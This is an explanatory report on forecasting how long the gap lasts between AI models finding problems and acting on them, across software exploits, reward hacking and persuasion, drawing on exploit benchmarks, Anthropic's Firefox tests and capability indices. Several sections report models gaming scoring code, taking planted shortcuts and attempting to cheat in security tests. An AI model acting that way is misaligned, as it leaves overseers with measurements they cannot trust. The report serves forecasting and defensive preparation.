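# Forecasting when an AI model that can find a problem becomes able to act on it

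## What is the difference between finding a problem and acting on it?

AI models have often been able to find an opportunity, such as a software flaw, before they could act on it. If that order holds reliably, the first ability gives people warning of the second. On 6 March 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks, but had succeeded in only two of several hundred attempts to turn those flaws into attacks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described the model as "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", but said the gap was unlikely to last very long at the current rate of progress.

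A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a new Anthropic model had largely closed the gap on the same flaws, although almost all its successes relied on two of them.

The gap between finding a problem and acting on it can also exist outside computer security. A model working on a task may notice a way to fool the scoring, and a model talking with a voter may work out which argument would change that person's mind. Using what it has found takes additional skill, and the amount varies widely.

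### Models, agents and tests

Claude is a large language model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. Developers turn such a model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it work towards a goal with little or no human oversight. An agent can run a program, read the result, change a file and try again.

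A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one, consisting of a sealed-off computing environment with the program under test and its source code, Anthropic's standard coding tool, and a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked the model to find a security flaw. A model that fails with one scaffold may succeed with another, so any claim that a model "can" do something means that it did so with particular tools and a particular budget.

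A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software from a general description of the weakness. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which sets out the model's test results, Anthropic reported CyberGym scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to compare them. For example, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic took from Cybench, another security benchmark, on each of ten tries.

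Model generations are successive releases within one developer's family of models. They are an uneven unit of time because two releases may be weeks or many months apart, and a family usually includes cheaper and more expensive models from about the same date. Repeating one test across generations at least keeps the measure the same. Anthropic has done this with a Firefox test, and later in 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on it.

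### Finding, acting and the time between them

Finding means correctly identifying an opportunity, whether or not the model can use it. Acting means using an identified opportunity to achieve the result it makes possible. The lag is the time between the first model that finds opportunities at a stated success rate and the first that acts on them at the same rate. The conversion rate is the share of found opportunities that the model can also act on. Response time is how long developers, defenders or governments need to prepare after a warning.

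These terms apply to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task through a loophole instead of doing what the task's designer intended. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The models exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the set-up of the task, and so got impossibly high scores.

Three invented cases illustrate the five terms. In the first, a web shop's checkout accepts a negative number of items. In the second, a model is told to speed up a program and can edit the file containing the code that times it. In the third, a resident is undecided before a local vote on a cycle lane.

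| Term | Software: the web shop | Reward hacking: the stopwatch | Persuasion: the local vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model points out that nothing stops a customer from ordering minus three items. | The model points out that it could edit the stopwatch. | The model works out that the resident worries about parking, and which argument would answer the worry. |
| Acting | On a test copy of the shop, the model places an order that makes the shop pay the customer. | The model alters the stopwatch, and a slow program gets a top score. | The model talks with the resident, who changes sides. |
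| Lag | A January model is the first to spot the fault in half of trials. A September model is the first to use it in half: eight months. | A March model is the first to spot the loophole in half of trials. A May model is the first to use it in half: two months. | A 2024 model is the first to pick the right argument for half of residents. A model released a year later is the first to win over half. |
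| Conversion rate | The model finds 20 faults in the shop and can use 5: 25%. | The model finds 10 loopholes and can use 9: 90%. | The model picks the right argument for 40 residents and wins over 4: 10%. |
| Response time | The shop needs six weeks to repair the checkout on all its sites. | The tester needs two days to move the stopwatch out of reach. | The council needs a month to send every household a factual leaflet. |

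A single model tested on a single day has a conversion rate. A lag needs dates. If F(p) is the release date of the first model to find at success rate p, and A(p) the release date of the first to act at that rate, then

lag(p) = A(p) − F(p).

Nothing in the formula makes the answer positive. If one model is the first to do both, the lag is zero.

The conversion rate counts distinct opportunities, so a hundred successful attacks through one flaw count once. This matters for Mythos Preview because two flaws accounted for most of its successes on Firefox. A discovery also has to be correct to count. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that look for software flaws, credits a discovery only when the software's maintainer, its vendor or an independent check confirms it. This standard is justified because maintainers have received large numbers of invalid reports. On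 real software, Lbath and colleagues can measure what share of a model's reports are correct, but nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. A benchmark built from known flaws can measure how many it missed, but is less like real work.

### Where the line falls in software

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit to cause harm. A proof of concept is an input that shows the flaw is real, usually by causing a crash, without giving an attacker control. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to gain access or run code. Producing a proof of concept counts as finding a problem, and producing an exploit counts as acting on it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept establishes only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. On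 one benchmark in the study, every model could trigger the flaws testers gave it, but only the more recent models got further.

Lbath and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, dividing the attacker's half of the work into discovering a flaw and validating it. They count a working exploit as one way to validate. A report that a model "validates vulnerabilities" may therefore refer to a crash or to a complete attack, which makes a large difference to the conversion rate.

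Nobody may ever be able to exploit some flaws, so a conversion rate below 100% can reflect the flaws as well as the model's ability. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The flaw lets an attacker corrupt only a few bytes of memory, and they expect that building a working exploit from it would be difficult. The model also found a more serious flaw in software that runs virtual machines, but could not produce a working exploit for that one either.

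Security researchers also sort flaws by who knows about them. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, who have had zero days to fix it. An N-day is a flaw that someone has disclosed or patched but that remains on machines without the fix. Research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in large organisations. Carlini and colleagues point out that zero-days are a better test of whether a model can find flaws, because it cannot have seen them in its training text. N-days suit tests of whether a model can act on a flaw, because testers can give it the flaw and see what it does with it.

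### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is how often it does it unasked. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) based a safety-testing scheme on this distinction. Some tests would check whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting software flaws and shaping people's beliefs, and others would check whether it is inclined to use them harmfully.

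A model may find a problem but be unable to act on it. This seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus 4.6, on the Firefox test, where models could choose which flaw to develop. Sonnet did better after the testers removed the two most exploitable flaws. Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had recognised those two as the best candidates, worked on them and failed, and that it explored the rest more thoroughly once they were gone. The evidence is thin, since this guess was based on a few transcripts.

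A model may also be able to use an opportunity but decline to. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. The agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs, and the same agent sometimes took it and sometimes didn't on tasks with identical structure. Not taking it therefore looks more like a matter of inclination than inability. This isn't proof, because Prasad and colleagues checked whether agents were aware of the shortcut only in runs where they had used it, and in some of the other runs the agent may never have noticed it.

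*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer because it measures understanding of the loophole separately from use. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest understanding score of the small models compared, 0.82, while base models of similar size, which had not been trained to follow instructions, scored 0.60 to 0.65. Yet the Instruct model exploited the loophole at a rate of 0.48, within the base models' range of 0.45 to 0.50. The paper attributes this to safety behaviour partly suppressing what the model knew how to do.

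*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model sometimes attempted to cheat in security tests, but that more capable models did not tend to do so more often.

To measure the lag between finding a problem and being able to act on it, testers have to tell the model to try to act. If they recorded only unprompted behaviour, a model that left a web shop's checkout alone would count as unable to abuse it, and the lag would appear to last until someone asked it to. Persuasion tests likewise need to measure whether opinions change when the model is instructed to change them. Most tests of reward hacking, however, record what models do unasked, and a model with a low rate on these tests may still be fully able to do it.

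Even proof that a capability exists is weak evidence of when anyone will use it. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed.

### What a useful warning requires

Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers study weaker models for early signs of what a stronger one would do. AI companies then wrote versions of this idea into their safety policies, which call for testing for a "precursor" ability and leaving enough of a gap before the dangerous one to put safeguards in place. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, objected that there was little support for assuming this gap. In one failure they describe, the gap is shorter than expected and the dangerous ability arrives between two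 scheduled tests. In another, there is no gap because a third factor produces both abilities together.

A model's ability to find a problem can give warning of its ability to act on it only if the ability to find comes first. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Such broad improvements could raise the abilities to find and to act at the same time.

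The interval must also be predictable. Lags of one, eight and fifteen months average eight months, and a defender who planned for that average would have been seven months late in the first case.

Forecasts must produce few false alarms, which occur when a model becomes able to find a problem but no model becomes able to act on it within the forecast time. These errors are harmful. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that intervenes too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

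Finally, the warning must arrive early enough for a response. The clock for defenders starts when somebody measures the finding ability, which may be well after a model first has it. If L is the lag, D the delay before anyone detects the first ability, and R the response time, the condition is

L − D > R.

If the lag between a model being able to find a problem and being able to act on it is eight months, and the detection delay is three months, five months remain for a repair. A repair that takes six months would come a month too late.

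The March 2026 statement partly met these requirements. Ben Asher and colleagues had the order right and expected the gap to close, but they gave no date. Carlini and colleagues published their results 32 days later, after about a month of testing, so the next model was probably being tested around the time the statement appeared.

A model's ability to find a problem might give better notice than that in several kinds of work: attacks on software, loopholes in the model's own tasks, long jobs that need many skills in sequence, and persuasion. In each, this depends on how long the lag between finding and acting lasts, whether it stays steady from one model generation to the next, and whether enough of it remains after detection for people to respond.

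## Why would finding come before acting?

The order in which models learn to find and exploit flaws is useful for forecasting only if it holds beyond one browser and one year. There are three general reasons to expect finding to come first. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A model can identify the right choice and still make a different one. Acting usually takes many steps in a row, any of which can fail. Researchers have measured all three effects on tasks unrelated to hacking, and they would produce lags of very different lengths between finding and acting.

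### Recognising a good answer

Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, but filling one in takes much longer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that, in general, producing an answer means searching a vast number of possibilities, while checking one does not. Anyone who can check an answer can therefore also produce one, given enough time to propose candidates and test each until one passes.

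In software, going from finding a problem to acting on it may take quite little extra effort. An agent can check exactly whether a candidate exploit works by running it on a test machine, and more attempts can make up for some missing skill. A model trying to change somebody's mind, by contrast, can only roughly judge what will work. Picking the candidate it judges best raises the average quality but doesn't guarantee success.

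*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) was an early attempt to measure the difference between finding and acting. The team trained models to answer a question (the generator), judge whether an answer had flaws (the discriminator), and describe a flaw in words (the critique). Most of the questions asked for a summary of one aspect of a text. To compare the three abilities on one scale, the team scored the generator by the average quality of a single answer. They then had the model write two answers and kept the one that its own judgement rated higher, or the one whose critique a human found less serious. The improvement over a single answer measured how far judging or critiquing was ahead of generating.

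Judging and critiquing were both ahead, except where the models could not do the task at all. Judging did better than critiquing on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the difference stayed about the same in larger models, which suggests that they sensed flaws they could not put into words. A vague sense that something is wrong with a piece of code would not count as finding, since somebody still has to say what the flaw is.

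Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the idea a formal definition, the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f on some task. The model writes many answers to each question (128 in their experiments), a verifier g scores them, and the researchers throw out those with low scores. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f).

In most of the tests, the same model produced the answers and checked them. When the checking method was reliable, the gap, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. The smallest models had almost no gap on mathematics, even though they got some answers right.

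The sudoku result fits least well with the idea that finding always comes first. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from about 9% to 26%. Smaller models in the same family, with up to 7 billion parameters, gained nothing. Checking a grid is far easier than filling one in, but it still takes some reasoning, which the smaller models lacked. A model family can therefore acquire both abilities at about the same size.

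On trivia questions, the generation-verification gap was below 1% for every model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. But *The Future of Facts* (2026), a later paper, describes a gap for factual questions.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. With a few exceptions, the share of steps they checked correctly was higher than the share they had solved correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the models check, because if only 30% of the steps in a solution are right, a model that marks every step wrong will agree with the human markers 70% of the time.

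Saunders and colleagues also pointed out that evaluation is not always easier, because judging a plan to solve climate change means answering hard questions in economics. These experiments are also difficult to apply to software, because they compare checking an answer with producing one, and finding a flaw in a browser is itself a search through millions of lines of code. The checking advantage explains why a model could recognise a flaw that someone pointed out to it before it could exploit one, but explains much less about why a model would discover flaws unaided and then fail to use them.

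### Knowing the right choice and not taking it

A model can also work out the best move, write it down, and then make a different one. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with a gambling problem called the multi-armed bandit. The player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible from a row of buttons, each of which pays random amounts around an unknown average. One standard strategy is to press the button with the highest score, where a button's score is its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed it. A button the player has never pressed has an infinite score.

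The team prompted Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 games. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model still pressed the best button it had already tried (the greedy choice) 58% of the time, and the button it had calculated to be best only 21% of the time. Other parts of the paper give slightly different figures, 89% for correct calculations and 64% for the greedy choice, but show the same pattern. In one printed example, the model had tried only two buttons. It wrote that the rest had infinite scores, then pressed green again, which had a score of 1.47, because that was "high enough to warrant another try".

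Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller Gemma 2 models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Both lost less to bad presses, and the smaller one also tried more of the buttons. At noughts and crosses, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the smaller model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. The team concluded that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, which is plausible, but they did not repeat the test comparing the models' calculations with their choices after training. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran such a test, with three buttons, on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read scientific papers. When the trained model's calculation was right, it pressed the right button 50.3% of the time, against 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gain is modest, and both models calculated correctly in fewer than a fifth of the steps.

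Reasoning before answering can have a larger effect. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools a task needed, and separately had them attempt the task. They counted the tasks on which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted those on which it did the reverse. Where tools were essential, this difference was 43 percentage points for the version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly and 2 points for the version that reasons first. On tasks that needed no tools, however, reasoning increased the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 9 points to 34, because the model more often recognised that it needed no tool and then called one anyway. A few models did better at acting than at judging.

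More recent models still have trouble when the job lasts longer. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) put four of them in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer port congestion, supplier failures and changes in demand from noisy weekly figures. A model received a skill score of 0 if it did no better than a simple ordering rule that ignored the warning signs, and 1 if it matched a statistical program that saw the same figures.

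| Model | Hidden problems it named | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models noticed nearly the same problems, usually within a week, yet two of them would have done better to ignore what they noticed. Some failures came from doing too little. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but counted the goods stuck behind it as available stock and stopped ordering. Others came from doing too much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with purchases that kept costing money long afterwards. Some of these failures differ from those in the button game, where the calculation determines which button to press. Knowing that a port is blocked doesn't determine how much to order, so a model can fail because it lacks a skill rather than because it ignores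 what it knows.

Caution may sometimes explain why a model finds a problem but does not act on it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested decisions about cancer treatment and found that models mentioned the correct next step but did not choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. The figure was highest for the most cautious models, so this failure looks more like a matter of propensity than of capability.

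The knowing-doing gap is therefore a poor reason to expect a long warning. A developer may be able to remove much of it by letting the model reason before it acts or by training it on results, and either change can arrive in a single release. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) did find the gap in games, even when models had stated their beliefs in words.

### Acting takes many steps in a row

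Suppose a model finds a given flaw with probability D. To use it, the model has to complete n further steps. If each step succeeds with probability s once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing two is s × s, and the chance of completing all of them is s^n. The acting rate E is then

E = D × s^n.

The factor s^n is the expected conversion rate from a single attempt at each flaw. With D = 0.9 and n = 20, a model that succeeds at 80% of steps turns a flaw into a result about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so about 32% of the time, even though it is no better at finding flaws.

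| Success rate per step (s) | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 20 steps, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 29% | 1% | 0.001% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 53% | 11% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 32% | 7% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 74% | 54% | 90% |

Acting rates with D = 0.9.

Estimating the lag requires an assumption about how fast s improves. Suppose the failure rate per step, 1 − s, halves every six months, starting from a model with D = 0.9 and s = 0.80. The success rate for acting passes 50% after about 5 months if the job takes 5 steps, 17 months if it takes 20, and 25 months if it takes 50. If the failure rate halves every three months, each wait is half as long. These speeds are invented, but at any speed, doubling the number of steps in a long job adds roughly one halving time to the lag. A lag measured on one kind of software may not apply to another, and the lag in any one field will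 shrink if progress speeds up.

The model also predicts a long period of almost no success followed by a fast rise. Under the six-month assumption, the 20-step job would succeed about once in 30,000 tries half a year before the start, and in more than half of tries a year and a half after it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same reasoning to work out how long a job a model can complete. If q is the success rate required, the longest job has about

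n = ln(q) / ln(s)

steps. For a 50% success rate, s = 0.95 allows about 13 steps, 0.99 allows 69 and 0.999 allows 693. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would hardly be visible.

They tested this on a job so simple that the model always knew what to do. The model received a list of words, each with a number. In every turn it was given one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of those answering without reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. In a version where models received all the words at once and could reason, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones can probably go further, but the experiment shows that execution problems alone can cause a lag between finding and acting, even when the model has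 all the knowledge it needs.

### Repeated attempts, recurring errors and recovery

An attacker can try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Once the model has found a flaw, the probability p that a single attempt to act on it succeeds is s^n. Making ten attempts at the 20-step job raises the acting rate from 1% to 10% at s = 0.80, and from 32% to 89% at s = 0.95. In the six-month example, ten attempts cut the lag from 17 months to about 4. A tester who allows one attempt and an attacker who can make ten would therefore see very different lags from the same model. However, the attacker needs a way to tell which attempt worked. Sinha and colleagues found only a marginal gain when they could only take a majority vote among parallel answers.

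The formula assumes that failures are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts overall. If it has a 10% chance with every flaw, it will exploit about 65% of them when given ten tries at each. If instead it always exploits one flaw in ten and can never exploit the others, it will exploit 10% however often it tries. Real cases probably fall in between, perhaps closer to the second, since almost all of Claude Mythos Preview's successes against Firefox came from two flaws. Training can also make attempts more alike. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own best answers, its chance of being right at least once in a few tries rose, but its chance in many tries fell.

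Errors can also recur within one attempt. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's record of its earlier turns, the model made more mistakes of its own. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer did not. Where this happens, s falls as the job goes on, and the true acting rate is lower than D × s^n.

Getting better at recognising mistakes can shorten the lag between finding and acting, even if the model is no better at any step on the first try. Suppose a model with s = 0.80 notices half of its failed steps and retries each of those once. Its effective success rate per step rises to 0.88, and its acting rate on the 20-step job rises from 1% to 8%.

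### Why pass-or-fail scores hide progress

A pass-or-fail test gives a model zero until it can complete the whole job, whether it fails at the second step or the nineteenth. A small test can also miss occasional successes, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a 50-task test. Defenders would see no progress for most of the quiet period, even though s was improving throughout.

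A similar puzzle started a long debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that extrapolating from smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities. If exploitation were emergent in this sense, even careful testing of current models would give little warning that later ones could do it.

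The best-known objection is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. A model writes a number in small pieces, called tokens, and an addition test usually counts the answer as right only if every token is right. If each of L tokens is correct with probability p, accuracy is roughly p^L, as in the chain-of-steps model. Steady improvement in p then looks like a jump in accuracy.

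Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. On a larger test, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of score, both of which give no credit for a near miss. They acknowledged that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation that treats them as independent matched the pattern they saw.

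Partial scores can help forecasters by revealing progress before the first success. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used graded stages for this purpose in browser exploitation. Even when partial scores rise smoothly, the jump in results can still be harmful, because an exploit that is 95% complete gives an attacker nothing, while a complete one may give control of a machine. Forecasters also need to know roughly how many steps remain and how hard they are, since one step that no model can yet do will keep the acting rate at zero, however well models do on the others.

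Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the objection fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that finer scores smooth out some of the jumps but not all. In some cases, training runs that differed only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. If exploitation behaves like that, a developer could accurately measure every step in the current model and still not know whether the next model would have the ability.

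## How can the lag be measured?

The lag, L(θ), is the time from when a model first finds problems at a chosen success rate, θ, to when a model first acts on them at that rate. Testers have to measure both rates on the same items, such as one set of software flaws. If they measure finding on difficult software and acting on easy exercises, the ability to act can seem to come first.

A single model's conversion rate is c = E / D, where D is the share of flaws it finds and E is the share it can exploit. The formula works only if the model found every flaw it exploited. In many exploitation tests, the testers tell the model about the flaw, so the share it exploits is already an estimate of the conversion rate.

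The choice of threshold can create or remove a lag. Suppose one model finds 30% of flaws and exploits none, and its successor finds 90% and exploits 40%. At a threshold of 40%, the successor is the first model to reach the threshold for either skill, and it reaches both at once, so the lag is zero. At 50%, it reaches the threshold only for finding flaws, so the lag has started but not ended. Defenders probably have more reason to watch low thresholds, because an attacker may need only one working exploit.

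Results near a threshold are also partly luck. If the threshold is 50%, a model with a true success rate of 45% has a 41% chance of passing a 20-item test. If testers try three such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 79%, and the recorded date will then be too early.

### Bounds instead of a single value

Developers improve their models continuously but release them months apart. A test on released models therefore shows only that an ability passed the threshold (50% in this invented example) sometime between two releases. Statisticians call this interval censoring.

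| Model | Release | Flaws found | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | January | 20% | 0% |
| Model 2 | May | 60% | 10% |
| Model 3 | October | 80% | 30% |
| Model 4 | February of the next year | 90% | 55% |

Going by release dates, the lag is nine months, from May to February. But a model released in March might already have found half the flaws, and one released in November might have exploited half. Finding passed 50% between January and May, and acting between October and February. The lag could be as short as five months (May to October) or as long as thirteen (January to February). In general, if d₀ and d₁ are the releases just before and just after finding passes the threshold, and e₀ and e₁ the same for acting,

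e₀ − d₁ ≤ L ≤ e₁ − d₀.

If the testers had started with Model 2, it would have passed the test for finding flaws immediately, and they couldn't have told how much earlier another model would have passed. They would have known only that the lag was at least five months. They would also have had only a minimum if they had stopped testing in October, before any model had exploited half the flaws.

If Model 2 had passed both thresholds at once, the bounds would run from −4 to +4 months. So even with a measured lag of zero, there may still have been a few months' warning that the releases were too far apart to reveal. More frequent releases narrow the bounds, and leading models seem to be replaced faster than they used to be. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capability index longer than any other model, according to the research group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

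Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the time between infection and symptoms, since they often know each event only to within a few days. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, advise against using the midpoint of each interval because this can bias the result. They also warn that early in an outbreak, people with long incubation periods are missing from the data because they don't have symptoms yet. For COVID-19 in early 2020, the average incubation period was estimated at 3.49 days without a correction for this and 4.69 days with one. The uncorrected estimate would have suggested a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14.

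If a forecaster averages the lag only over the kinds of software that models can already exploit, the average will be too short, because the longest lags are still running. The alarms would then come too early. It is better to list every kind of flaw that models have learned to find, and to record each unfinished case as lasting at least the number of months elapsed so far.

### Which clock to use

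Even for the same two models, the lag depends on which dates one uses. In another invented case with two developers, North built the first model to find flaws at the chosen rate, and South built the first to exploit them. South used its model internally for seven months before releasing it.

| Clock | North's model (finding) | South's model (acting) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | March | August | 5 months |
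| First internal use | February | January | −1 month |
| Model generation | Fourth in its family | Second in its family | No common scale |
| Training compute | 10 units | 6 units | −4 units |
| Capability index | 150 points | 153 points | 3 points |

In the Firefox case, the lag depends on whether it is measured to internal use or to release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, ten days before outsiders heard about the gap between finding and exploiting in Claude Opus 4.6. The early version may have been worse at exploitation than the one Anthropic later tested, so the ability could have arrived after 24 February. Mythos Preview doesn't count if the lag is measured to general release, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners.

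The useful date for software maintainers is when attackers could get hold of a model, while for the developer, or a government that can ask the developer to wait, it is when the model was first used internally. Either kind of date works, as long as the same kind marks both the start and the end of the lag.

Measuring the lag in model generations works only within one family of models. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its previous frontier model, so the step from it to Mythos Preview is one generation, the smallest nonzero lag this method can measure.

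Measuring the lag in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has the advantage of ignoring release schedules. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a later model can learn to exploit flaws with less compute than it took to train the first model that could find them. This is why South's model has a negative lag.

A general capability index measures what models can do instead of what went into them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by fitting a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model with capability C, on a benchmark of difficulty H, scores

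score = σ(α(C − H)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The curve is S-shaped. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores close to 0%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model far above it scores close to 100%. Scores rise more gradually when a benchmark mixes easy and hard items, so the slope α is smaller.

Finding and acting can serve as two benchmarks on this scale. Solving the formula for the capability needed to score θ gives

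C(θ) = H + ln(θ / (1 − θ)) / α.

At a threshold of 50%, the second term is zero, so the lag in index units is the difficulty of acting minus the difficulty of finding. If the two slopes are equal, the lag is the same at every threshold. If acting has the smaller slope, the lag gets longer as the threshold rises.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If acting on a problem were 0.4 units harder than finding it, the lag would be about nine months, or seven to eleven months across the confidence interval.

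The index has two weaknesses for measuring the lag. First, Ho and colleagues point out that new benchmarks tend to look harder than they are when nearly every model scores close to zero. A new exploitation test is likely to be one of these, which would make the lag look too long. Second, the index gives each model a single score, although models specialise. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, so a model can be better at exploitation than its general score suggests.

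Converting index points back into months requires care because the pace of progress changes. Using a regularly updated version of the index on a different scale, Epoch AI found that the leading models had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. A seven-point lag would be six months at the faster pace and fourteen at the slower one. Even the current average pace can mislead. In 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, which Epoch AI also measured as four months, but at 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months.

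The calendar and the index also give different results for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend. The step from Opus 4.6 was short in calendar time but large in capability, and at the ordinary rate of progress it would probably have taken several months longer. An index is therefore better for comparing lags, but calendar time determines how long defenders have to make repairs.

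### The Forescout surveys

The security company Forescout tested models' ability to find and exploit software flaws in two surveys a year apart, using the same four tasks. In two of the tasks, a model had to find the flaw in a short piece of code, one from a file server and one from a program that uses a cipher. In the other two, it had to write working exploits for small practice programs from a hacking game, one harder than the other.

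Forescout ran the 2025 tests between February and April on models from commercial, open-source and underground sources. It said the study covered 50 models, but the results list 44 because the testers could not try 12 of the underground services. In 2026, Forescout tested eight models.

| Task | Passed in 2025 (44 models) | Passed in 2026 (8 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the file-server flaw | 52% | 100% |
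| Find the cipher-program flaw | 45% | 100% |
| Write the easier exploit | 34% | 50% |
| Write the harder exploit | 7% | 25% |

About half the models could find flaws in 2025, and half could write the easier exploit in 2026. This suggests that the ability to act lags the ability to find by about a year.

This lag describes the typical model, however, while L(θ) describes the first model to reach a given success rate. DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT o3-mini-high had already produced the harder exploit in 2025, but each needed a person to run commands and correct its mistakes. If that help is allowed, the best models could already do both at the first survey, so the data don't show which ability came first.

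The bounds are also wide. If the threshold is success by half of all models, the file-server task had already passed it in 2025. The easier exploit reached it at some point between the surveys, so its lag behind the file-server task could be anything above zero. The harder exploit had still not reached it in 2026, so its lag is at least about a year. That lower bound would hold even if the one model that refused to write exploits had succeeded.

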